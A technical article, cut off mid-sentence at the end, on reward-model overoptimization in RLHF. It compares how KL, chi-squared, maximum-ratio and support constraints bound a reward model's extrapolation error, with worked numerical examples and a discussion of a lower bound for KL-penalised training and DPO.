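# KL, chi-squared and support constraints as limits on reward-model extrapolation

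## Reward models, preference data and the penalty for leaving the reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score. The language model is then trained to raise that score. The score is a proxy for the true reward, which is what people want and which nobody observes directly. Because the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, its score may be badly wrong for responses unlike any that people compared, and a language model trained hard to raise the score can drift towards such responses. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

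Developers usually guard against this by penalising movement away from the model they started with, which they usually measure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Several authors think that measure is too lenient and propose penalising the chi-squared divergence, capping how much likelier any one response may become, or keeping the model to responses that the data support. All of these proposals start from the same training procedure.

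### From comparisons to a score

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the language model is the policy and a whole response is the action, so π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. Training starts from the reference policy, π_ref, which is a model that developers have already tuned on examples of good answers.

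*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next step: for each prompt, developers sample two responses from the reference policy and a human labeller picks the better one. For OpenAI's InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), labellers instead ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Developers also like to reuse public preference datasets, but the model that produced the responses may be unavailable. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reference policy on the preferred responses. This is a compromise, because the penalty measures distance from the stand-in, now used as π_ref, while the reward model's accuracy depends on the policy that produced the data. Most of the theory assumes that the two policies are the same.

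To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a true reward r(x,y) and that the labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response one point better wins 73% of the time, and one three points better wins 95%. The reward model r̂ is typically a copy of the tuned language model with its last layer replaced by a single numerical output. Developers fit it by minimising, over all pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the average of

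−log σ(r̂(x,y⁺) − r̂(x,y⁻)).

This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes a single consistent reward, which is a simplification even where data are plentiful. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that human preferences are sometimes cyclic (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and that annotators disagree with one another. The resulting errors affect familiar and unfamiliar responses alike, so staying close to the reference policy does not correct them.

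### Two ways to train on the score

With a reward model in hand, developers choose the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the mean runs over prompts and over the new policy's own responses. Since the KL divergence is the mean of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) under the new policy, the penalty amounts to a charge on each sampled response. A response ten times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy costs 2.3β points of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: it holds the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

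This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy, reweighted exponentially by score. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs this formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The second term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry probability, and one can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO loss is the average over pairs of

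−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

DPO training needs no sampling from the policy, so it takes much less compute. It still uses a reward implicitly, in the form of β times the log ratio. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum and not during training, and they think this is why it overfits more easily than reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty.

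### Accurate on the reference policy, wrong elsewhere

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges to supply the true reward, and found that this reward first rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. DPO and related methods show much the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to results from these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward.

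A reward model can be accurate on a test set and still mislead the policy trained on it. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the trained policy gives them with probabilities 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10. Pairs that set C against another response make up about 2% of the pairs sampled from the reference policy. A reward model that ranked all of them wrongly would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy on a held-out test set, which few developers would notice. Among pairs sampled from the new policy, the same mistake affects 18%. Training tends to move the policy toward such mistakes, because if the reward model scores C too high, the policy is rewarded for producing it more often.

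Extrapolation error differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training pairs but badly on new pairs from the same source, so a held-out test reveals the problem and more data from that source reduces it. Extrapolation error can go undetected in a held-out test because the test responses also come from the reference policy.

Whether more data would fix the error depends on its cause. If the reward model is flexible enough to express the true reward and C is merely rare, enough comparisons will eventually let the model estimate C's reward accurately. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider the case in which no setting of the reward model's parameters matches the true reward exactly. With unlimited data, the fit then converges to the best approximation on the reference policy's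 responses, which is generally not the best approximation on a later policy's responses. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve may be accurate there but badly wrong beyond it, and more points from the same stretch will not help. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, draw the line at a similar place. For them overoptimization is a counterfactual problem: the data leave out some of the things the policy could do, so the policy has no way to learn what would follow from doing them. They cite in support the fact that collecting fresh feedback during training reduces the problem. (The vocabulary in this literature is not tidy. The same paper also speaks of policies "overfitting" to an inaccurate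 reward model.)

A reward model need not fail as soon as the policy moves. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a learned reward through 100-step training runs on the small model Qwen3-1.7B and checked all 25,600 sampled answers in each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy never found answers that the reward systematically overrated. These were short runs on questions with checkable answers, an easier setting than open-ended preference. Extrapolation error still varies in size from case to case, and a penalty on distance from the reference policy relies on a guess that the error will be larger farther away.

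### Measuring the distance

The penalties in dispute all use the density ratio, which is a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The ratio is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 10 for C. The penalties differ in how they summarise these ratios.

- The KL divergence is the mean of the logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.
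- The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the mean of the density ratio itself under the new policy, minus one.
- The maximum ratio is the largest density ratio of any response.

| Response | Reference policy | New policy | Density ratio | Term in the KL | Term in the mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0.810 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.5 | −0.062 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
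| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.168 | 1.855 |

The KL divergence is 0.17 nats, χ² is 0.855 and the maximum ratio is 10. With many prompts, the KL divergence and χ² are averages over the prompts, and the maximum ratio is the largest across all of them.

The coverage coefficient, C^π, is one plus the chi-squared divergence of a policy π from the policy that produced the data. It is 1 when the two policies are identical, and a large value means the data cover π poorly. Here it is 1.855 if the reference policy produced the data. Some theorems require the coefficient to be small for only one comparator policy, while others require this for every policy the learner might choose.

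Support, a cruder notion, is the set of responses to which the policy that produced the data gives a probability above zero, or above some stated threshold. With the threshold at zero, all three responses are in the support. At 0.05, C falls outside it, and the new policy puts a tenth of its probability outside the support. For language models, the threshold must be above zero to exclude any response, because, as Ackermann and colleagues observe, their output layer gives every possible response some positive probability. If the reference policy gave C a probability of exactly zero, the KL divergence, χ² and the maximum ratio would all be infinite.

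On a common logarithmic scale the three measures always fall in the same order:

KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ log(maximum ratio).

In the example, the inequalities are 0.17 ≤ 0.62 ≤ 2.30. The first holds because the mean of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the mean, and the second because a mean is never more than the maximum. They are also a special case of a more general result. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that, in a family of divergences indexed by a number called the order, the divergence never falls as the order rises. The three quantities above have orders one, two and infinity. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) notes that a higher order puts more weight on large density ratios. The three quantities are equal when the new policy is the reference policy with some responses removed and the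 probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion.

The gap between the KL divergence and the mean ratio grows if C is rarer under the reference policy. If the reference policy had given C a probability of 0.001, its density ratio would be 100. Its term in the KL divergence would double, from 0.23 to 0.46, while its term in the mean ratio would go from 1 to 10. Real responses can have much larger density ratios, because the ratio of a whole response is the product of the ratios of its tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time). If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely, though the logarithm of that ratio is still under 10.

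Some papers define χ² as half of the quantity used here. Huang and colleagues do this, so their coverage coefficient is 1 + 2χ², and the example's χ² would be 0.43 under their definition. In their training objective, they also use the same symbol for the mean density ratio. This doesn't change the optimum once β is rescaled, but it can confuse a reader who compares formulas. All values of χ² from here on follow the unhalved definition.

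### KL in current practice

The KL divergence remains the default penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls a KL penalty towards a reference policy the most popular form of regularisation, "used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026", and says that many rival techniques have appeared and then disappeared in the next generation of models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, likewise describe a fixed divergence budget as the consensus recipe.

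They ask how large the KL budget should be in an idealised model where the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. They show that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of budget. Independence is a strong assumption, since real reward models generalise from one response to another, but the formula also closely fitted experiments with real reward models.

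*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent methods that train on rule-based rewards, such as DAPO, depart from the consensus and drop the KL term to improve performance. Another, ProRL, keeps the term but periodically resets the reference policy, so the penalty never holds the model to a starting point it has moved far from.

Liu and colleagues also show that what developers call a KL penalty may be something weaker. In the older algorithm PPO, the pull back towards the reference policy on a sampled response is proportional to the logarithm of the response's density ratio. GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, uses one minus the inverse of the ratio instead. The two terms nearly agree when the ratio is close to one, but the GRPO term never exceeds one, however much more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference.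 At a ratio of 10 the PPO term is 2.3 and the GRPO term 0.9; at 1,000 they are 6.9 and 0.999.

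## How much reward error each constraint lets through

Theorists use a change of measure to work out the error on a new policy's responses from the error measured on the reference policy's responses. *A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making* (2024) describes this as replacing the probability distribution used to compute a mean, which introduces a term for the divergence between the two distributions and sometimes changes the quantity being averaged.

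Write e(x,y) for the size of the reward model's error on a response, w for the density ratio, and E_ref and E_π for means under the reference policy and the new policy. Everything in this section starts from one identity:

E_π[e] = E_ref[w · e].

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, an error of one point on C adds 0.01 to the mean error under the reference policy and 0.10 under the new one, because C's density ratio is 10. The mean error is largest when the largest ratios fall on the largest errors. A constraint on the policy limits the ratios, and the less strictly it limits them, the more we need to know about the errors to bound their mean.

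### Four constraints and the error measures they need

The simplest case is a cap on the ratio w. If w never exceeds M, then E_π[e] ≤ M · E_ref[e], so knowing the mean absolute error under the reference policy is enough to bound it under π.

For the chi-squared divergence, the tool is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the mean of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. The mean square of w under the reference policy is the same number as the mean of w under the new policy, which is 1 + χ², the coverage coefficient if the reference policy produced the data. Hence

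E_π[e] ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E_ref[e²]).

The KL divergence needs the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023) traces back to Gibbs in 1902. For any positive number λ,

λ · E_π[e] ≤ KL + log E_ref[exp(λe)].

The last term contains an exponential moment, which weights large errors exponentially more than small ones. One may choose the λ that gives the lowest bound. The inequality can't be improved in general. *Lecture Notes* (2019), on robust statistical learning, proves that it becomes an equality for the distribution that reweights the reference by exp(λe). This distribution has the same formula as the best KL-penalised policy, with the error in place of the score and λ in place of 1/β.

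If the new policy only has to stay within the support, the density ratios can take any value. The only bound on the mean reward error is then the largest error on the support, since a mean cannot exceed the largest value being averaged.

| Constraint on the new policy | Error measure under the reference policy | Bound on the mean error under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio at most M | Mean absolute error | M · E_ref[e] |
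| Chi-squared divergence | Mean squared error | √((1 + χ²) · E_ref[e²]) |
| KL divergence | Exponential moment | (KL + log E_ref[exp(λe)]) / λ, for any λ > 0 |
| Support only | Worst error on the support | max e |

Three of the four rows belong to one family. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, list an inequality with an adjustable order α greater than one:

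E_π[e] ≤ (E_ref[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_ref[e^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α).

Setting α = 2 gives the chi-squared row. As α grows without limit, the first factor tends to the maximum ratio and the second to the mean absolute error. As α falls towards one, the first factor tends to one and the second to the worst error on the support. The KL bound lies just above that lower end. It requires the error to have a finite exponential moment, which is a stronger condition than a finite mean of any fixed power of the error but slightly weaker than boundedness. Heavy-tailed error can make that moment infinite, in which case the KL bound gives no limit on the error.

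The support constraint restricts the policy very little, but its bound depends on the worst error, which is the hardest of the four quantities to know. Some work on robust reinforcement learning assumes that the proxy reward is within a constant c of the true reward everywhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject that assumption because, in many of the realistic cases they examined, the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They require only that the proxy and true rewards be positively correlated under a base policy, which corresponds to the reference policy here. This condition allows the proxy to be extremely wrong in states the base policy rarely visits. Correlation is also a measure of squared error, since two rewards rescaled to mean zero and variance one, with correlation r, have a mean squared difference of 2(1 − r).

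The support constraint is more useful with a positive threshold τ, so that it allows only responses with probability at least τ under the reference policy. An error of size B on any of these responses adds at least τB² to the mean squared error for that prompt, E_ref[e²], so no error on the support can exceed √(E_ref[e²]/τ). This bound disappears when τ is zero.

### A one-in-a-million response

Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the reward model scores that response one point too high and every other response correctly. The new policy raises that probability to 0.1 and scales the others down in proportion. Its mean reward error is then 0.1.

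The flawed response has a density ratio of 100,000, and every other response has a ratio of about 0.9. The KL divergence is

0.1 · log(100,000) + 0.9 · log(0.9) ≈ 1.151 − 0.095 = 1.06 nats.

The mean ratio is 0.1 · 100,000 + 0.9 · 0.9 ≈ 10,000.8, so χ² is about 10,000. This makes the policy look extremely far from the reference policy, while its KL divergence makes it look only modestly different.

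The mean squared error under the reference policy is 10⁻⁶, so the chi-squared bound is √(10,000.8 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.100004, against a true error of 0.1. Cauchy-Schwarz is exact when the ratio is proportional to the error, and here it nearly is, because both are large on one response and small on the rest. The Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins inequality, which Ohnishi and Honorio also list, instead bounds the *increase* in mean error by √(χ² · Var_ref(e)), where Var_ref is the variance under the reference policy. In this example, the increase equals the bound.

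The maximum ratio also gives 0.1, since 100,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.1. The support bound gives 1, which is ten times too high. The KL bound is exact if one knows the exponential moment for this particular flaw. At λ ≈ 11.6 the moment is 1.11 and the bound is 0.1. The difficulty comes when one fixes a KL budget in advance and has to work out what it rules out.

### What a KL budget guarantees

If the error is bounded, a KL budget does guarantee something. Take a set of responses with total reference probability p and apply the Donsker-Varadhan inequality to a function that equals log(1/p) on the set and zero elsewhere. The exponential moment is then p · (1/p) + (1 − p), which is less than 2. If the new policy stays within a KL budget of D and puts probability q on the set, then

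q · log(1/p) ≤ D + log 2, and so q ≤ (D + log 2) / log(1/p).

People often shorten this bound to D/log(1/p), which scales correctly but is slightly too low. For the one-in-a-million response with D = 1.06, the short form gives 0.08, the full bound gives 0.13, and the true value is 0.10.

The argument extends to any error that is at most B in absolute value. If the mean absolute error under the reference policy is m, the mean error under the new policy is at most B · (D + log 2)/log(B/m), where D is the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. A better reward model has a smaller m, but this lowers the bound only slowly because the bound depends on m through its logarithm.

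One nat of KL and one unit of χ² allow different amounts of change, so one way to compare the constraints fairly is to choose budgets that allow the same useful change. Suppose the reference policy gives two good responses, each half the time, and developers want the new policy to be able to give the better one every time. This requires a KL budget of log 2 (about 0.69 nats), a χ² budget of 1, or a ratio cap of 2. The table below shows the largest mean error each of these budgets allows on another prompt where a response is overrated by one point.

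| Reference probability of the overrated response | KL at most 0.69 | χ² at most 1 | Ratio at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in a million | 0.068 | 0.0010 | 0.000002 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.048 | 0.00010 | 0.00000002 |

In this table, the mean squared error equals the probability in the first column, so it falls by a factor of 10,000 between the second and last rows. The error that the χ² budget allows falls by a factor of 100, because it scales with the square root of the mean squared error, while the error that the KL budget allows falls by a factor of 2.4. To hold the one-in-a-million error to 0.001 by KL alone, developers would have to cut the budget to about 0.006 nats. The policy could then shift an even choice between two good responses only to about 55 to 45.

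The order of the constraints depends on that choice of budgets. The policy in the one-in-a-million example would need a χ² budget of 10,000. That budget places no limit on a flaw with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, while a KL budget of 1.06 nats still limits it.

KL also does much better when the errors are small and widespread. If the signed error has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s under the reference policy, the best choice of λ turns the Donsker-Varadhan bound into s · √(2 · KL). This shrinks in direct proportion to s. For a policy with a KL divergence of 1.06 nats and a χ² of 10,000, the KL bound is about 1.5s and the chi-squared bound is about 100s. (Aouad and colleagues' square-root formula likewise assumes normal distributions.)

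The choice between KL and chi-squared therefore depends on what kind of error the reward model makes. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁶ could mean that every score is off by a thousandth of a point, or that one response in a million is off by a whole point. In the first case, no policy can have a mean error above 0.001, but in the second, a policy within 1.06 nats of the reference can have a mean error of 0.1. The chi-squared bound is the same in both cases because the mean squared error is the only measure of reward error it uses. The KL bound depends on which case holds, so anyone who has only the mean squared error and a limit on the largest error must assume the worse one.

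When developers subtract a penalty instead of fixing a budget, the same inequalities limit what a policy can gain from reward error after paying for its departure from the reference. With λ = 1/β, the Donsker-Varadhan inequality becomes

E_π[e] − β · KL ≤ β · log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

An additive inequality from Ohnishi and Honorio gives, for a chi-squared penalty of the same weight,

E_π[e] − β · χ² ≤ E_ref[e] + Var_ref(e)/(4β).

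For the one-in-a-million response at β = 0.1, the KL limit is about 0.002 and the chi-squared limit is about 0.0000035. Halving β to 0.05 raises the KL limit to 0.31 and the chi-squared limit to 0.000006. The chi-squared limit depends on 1/β, whereas the KL limit depends on e^(1/β), which is large enough to offset a probability of one in a million once β is small enough.

### Why preference data control squared error

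A bound that depends on the reward model's mean squared error is useful only if training keeps that error small. Preference training keeps the error small for differences between rewards, since comparisons provide information only about those differences.

Differences are enough, because what matters in choosing a policy is how much it improves on the reference policy. For a pair of responses y and y′, let d be the error in the estimated difference between their rewards:

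d = [r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′)] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)].

If y comes from the new policy and y′ from the reference policy, the mean of d equals the error in the proxy's estimate of the improvement. Only the distribution of y differs from that in pairs drawn entirely from the reference policy, so the density ratio of the pair is the density ratio of y. Cauchy-Schwarz then bounds the error in the estimated improvement by √((1 + χ²) · ε²), where ε² is the mean of d² over pairs from the reference policy. This is the core of a lemma by Huang and colleagues. Their version has an additional factor of at least two, because their method derives rewards from a policy, as DPO does, and these implicit rewards can range more widely than the true ones.

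The Bradley-Terry loss keeps ε² down because it behaves like a squared error near its minimum. If the true reward difference for a pair is z and the model's estimate is off by a small amount d, the expected loss rises by about ½ · σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)) · d². For two equally good responses, an estimate that is off by one point raises the expected loss by about 0.12 nats. Training averages this increase over pairs from the reference policy, so a rare response with a large error contributes in proportion to its probability and roughly the square of its error, at least while the error is moderate. The loss has no term like the exponential moment in the KL bound.

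Huang and colleagues make this precise in three steps, assuming that the set of candidate reward functions is finite and includes the true one.

1. A standard theorem on maximum likelihood shows that the fitted preference probabilities approach the true ones. Their mean squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most 2 · log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of comparisons and N the number of candidates.
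2. For a choice between two responses, a small Hellinger distance forces the two preference probabilities to be close.
3. Inverting the function σ turns close probabilities into close reward differences, at a price that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

If true rewards lie between 0 and R, and estimated differences are clipped to 2R in either direction, the result is

ε² ≤ 128 · R² · e^(4R) · log(N/δ) / n.

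The exponential arises because it takes a great many comparisons to tell large reward differences apart. A response that is five points better wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one that is six points better wins 99.8%. The constant is far too large for practical use, since at R = 1 it is already about 7,000 before the logarithm of the number of candidates is included, but the result does establish how fast the error falls. The squared error falls as 1/n, so the chi-squared bound on the error under a fixed new policy falls as √((1 + χ²)/n), and a hundred times as many comparisons cut it by a factor of ten. With a KL budget and a bounded error, the bound falls only as 1/log n.

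The rate depends on the candidates including the true reward. When they don't, as in the case Ackermann and colleagues study, ε² levels off above zero no matter how many comparisons are collected. The chi-squared bound still holds, but it also levels off, at √(1 + χ²) times the square root of that limit.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods that learn only from comparisons sampled from the starting policy cannot improve on a square-root rate in the worst case. The paper studies policies whose log probabilities depend linearly on a fixed list of numerical features of the response. For an unfavourable starting policy, the error in any such method's estimated parameters is at least of order √(coverage/n), ignoring factors that depend on the number of features.

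Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under the sampling policy. Their measure never exceeds the maximum density ratio, which can be far larger. If the true reward rose steadily with a single feature, the reward model could learn the slope from comparisons among common responses and accurately score a one-in-a-million response it had never seen. The coefficient used here is based on density ratios, which don't account for this generalization, and all four inequalities in the first table share this weakness. They hold for every possible pattern of errors, including patterns that a given reward model could never produce. When χ² is large, the data therefore do not rule out a large error, but the actual error may still be small.

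## Why a KL penalty can fail when the data are thin

A KL budget allows a large reward error when some responses are rare in the data. Training may not produce this error, since the worst policy within the budget may be one that nobody would train. A better test is to work out which policy the KL-penalised objective selects in a small problem where the comparisons miss something important.

### The policy that a KL penalty selects

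Write π* for the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

To prove that no other policy does as well, solve this formula for r̂, as DPO does, and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π and any one prompt, this gives

E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximiser.

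The density ratio of this policy is exp(r̂/β)/Z. If scores lie between 0 and R_max, the ratio can approach exp(R_max/β). This happens when a very rare response scores R_max and everything else scores 0, because Z then stays near one. Suppose R_max is 1 and the rare response has a reference probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, and the response has a density ratio of 21,600 and a probability of 2%. At β = 0.05, the limit is 485 million, and its probability rises to 99.8%.

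The logarithm in the penalty makes this possible. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability p incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p). At β = 0.1, that is 0.53 points of reward for a response with a probability of 1 in 200. Making the response a thousand times rarer adds only 0.69 points, but it cuts the expected number of comparisons that include the response by a factor of a thousand.

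A larger β limits the density ratio but also holds the policy near the reference even where the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues argue that β must therefore shrink as a power of 1/n as the number of comparisons n grows. With β = 1/√n and R_max = 1, the limit on the density ratio is about 22,000 for 100 comparisons and about 10⁴³ for 10,000. A guarantee that depends on the largest ratio any candidate policy might have is then useless, because that ratio grows much faster than more data can reduce the error.

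### Four responses and a hundred comparisons

Huang and colleagues illustrate the failure with one prompt and four possible responses. Their construction works for any number of comparisons n and gives each of two rare responses a reference probability of 1/(2n). The numbers for n = 100 are as follows, with names added here for convenience.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
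|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model can express only two reward functions, the true one and the one in the last column, which swaps the rewards of the good and bad responses. Each comparison draws two responses from the reference policy, so the chance that 100 comparisons include neither rare response is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. When that happens, the two reward functions predict the same preferences on every pair in the data, so their losses are equal and the fit may return the wrong one.

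Huang and colleagues assume that the tie always breaks the wrong way, as is usual in a worst-case analysis. Breaking it by coin toss would halve the 13%. But seeing a rare response once would not guarantee that the fit picks the right reward function. The good response beats the safe one only 62% of the time, and if it loses the only such comparison in the data, the fit picks the wrong function.

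Nobody could reliably learn to give the good response from such data. The policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of 200. The policy that always gives the safe response has a coverage coefficient of only 2 and earns 0.5, so we can reasonably expect a training method to do about as well. The reference policy earns 0.255.

The next table shows the KL-optimal policy for the wrong fitted reward. The figures are calculated from the formula for π*, not measured in experiments.

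| β | Probability of safe | Probability of bad | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.010 | 0.319 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.020 | 0.379 | 0.362 |
| 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.081 | 0.498 | 0.418 |
| 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.213 | 0.593 | 0.380 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.596 | 0.797 | 0.201 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

As β falls, the proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward rises and then falls. Below a β of about 0.11, the trained policy is worse than the reference policy.

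At β = 0.1 the policy puts about 0.60 of its probability on the bad response. Its KL divergence from the reference is 2.75 nats, so the penalty is 0.27 and the objective comes to 0.52. Always giving the safe response would score only 0.43 on the same objective. The policy is doing exactly what the objective asks, and no improvement in the training algorithm would help. (A chi-squared penalty with the same β would subtract 7 points for this policy.)

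DPO gives the same result if its candidate policies are the KL-optimal policies for the two reward functions. It also makes every response in the data less likely. At β = 0.1, the probability of the safe response falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and that of the filler from 0.49 to 0.003. Practitioners have often noticed that DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and Huang and colleagues offer this kind of extrapolation as one explanation.

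The best β is about 0.22. The true reward is then 0.418, about 0.08 less than always giving the safe response would earn. At this β, the policy gives the bad response 8% of the time and the filler another 8%. A smaller β would shift more probability to the bad response, and a larger one would leave more on the filler. Developers would have trouble finding this value, since the proxy reward keeps improving as β falls well below it.

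### A lower bound for every β

The four responses alone do not show that KL fails at every β. With β set to 1/log n, the shortfall is about 1/(√n + 2), which falls at a respectable rate, from 0.08 for 100 comparisons to 0.01 for 10,000. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out every β takes a more complicated construction, which they give in an appendix.

The appendix adds a second prompt, equally common, with the same four responses and the same reference probabilities. On this prompt, the safe response has reward ζ = log 2/(2 log n), about 0.075 when n is 100, and the others have reward zero. Both candidate reward functions agree on these values. A policy can exploit such a small difference in reward only if β is small, but on the original prompt a small β leads it to the bad response.

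The resulting theorem holds for every n of at least 2. The true reward is one of two candidates, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the comparator policy, which always gives the safe response, has a density ratio of at most 2. With probability at least 0.06, the learned policy falls short of the comparator by

- at least 1/16 if β is at most 1/(2 log n), and
- at least log 2/(16 log n) if β is larger.

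In the first case the policy gives the bad response at least about half the time on the original prompt. In the second, exp(ζ/β) is at most 2, so the policy gives the safe response at most two thirds of the time on the added prompt. (The published proof reaches the figure of 0.06 by counting one response per comparison instead of two. Counting both gives (1 − 1/n)²ⁿ, which is never below 0.0625, so the figure stands.)

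The constants are small, and at n = 100 the second bound is only 0.009. The actual shortfall at the best β is 0.057 with 100 comparisons, 0.013 with 10,000 and 0.006 with a million. Huang and colleagues prove a 1/√n rate for a chi-squared penalty on the same problem. At that rate, a shortfall of 0.057 with 100 comparisons would shrink to 0.0006 with a million.

The result concerns the worst case, and the problem changes with n. The rare responses become rarer as the data grow, so more data never make up for their rarity. In any one fixed problem, enough comparisons would eventually include both rare responses and identify the true reward. The proof also relies on using a single β for both prompts. A developer who knew which prompt had thin data could use a larger β there and avoid this failure, but a plain KL penalty does not identify that prompt. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee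 that holds whenever the data cover the comparator policy, but it does not show how often KL-penalised training fails in practice.

### Adding a fine-tuning loss

One popular remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss to DPO, which pushes the policy to imitate a chosen set of responses, usually the preferred ones in the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive such a method from theory and call it Regularized Preference Optimization. Its loss is

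DPO loss + ηβ · E_base[−log π(y|x)],

where the mean runs over responses from a baseline policy and η sets the weight.

In their example, the data contain one comparison, in which response A beats response B, and a third response, C, never appears. If A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, the DPO loss is log(1 + (π(B)/π(A))^β). Any policy that never gives B has zero loss, including one that gives A half the time and C the other half, even though C is the worst response. Adding the SFT loss leaves the policy that always gives A as the only optimum, because the SFT loss rewards imitating A.

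Liu and colleagues point out that β changes only the size of each comparison's gradient in DPO, while the SFT loss changes the gradient's direction.

The SFT loss does not help DPO choose between the only two policies available in Huang and colleagues' construction. These policies are identical except that the probabilities of the good and bad responses are swapped. The data contain only the safe and filler responses, which have the same probabilities under both policies, so imitating the preferred responses cannot distinguish the policies. Imitating samples from the reference policy does not help either, because the good and bad responses are equally likely under it. The theorem therefore covers DPO with an SFT loss of any weight, including zero, which is ordinary DPO.

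This looks like a contradiction, since Liu and colleagues prove that their approach works whenever the data cover the comparator policy. Their proof starts from a different problem, however, in which an adversary chooses the reward function after seeing the policy:

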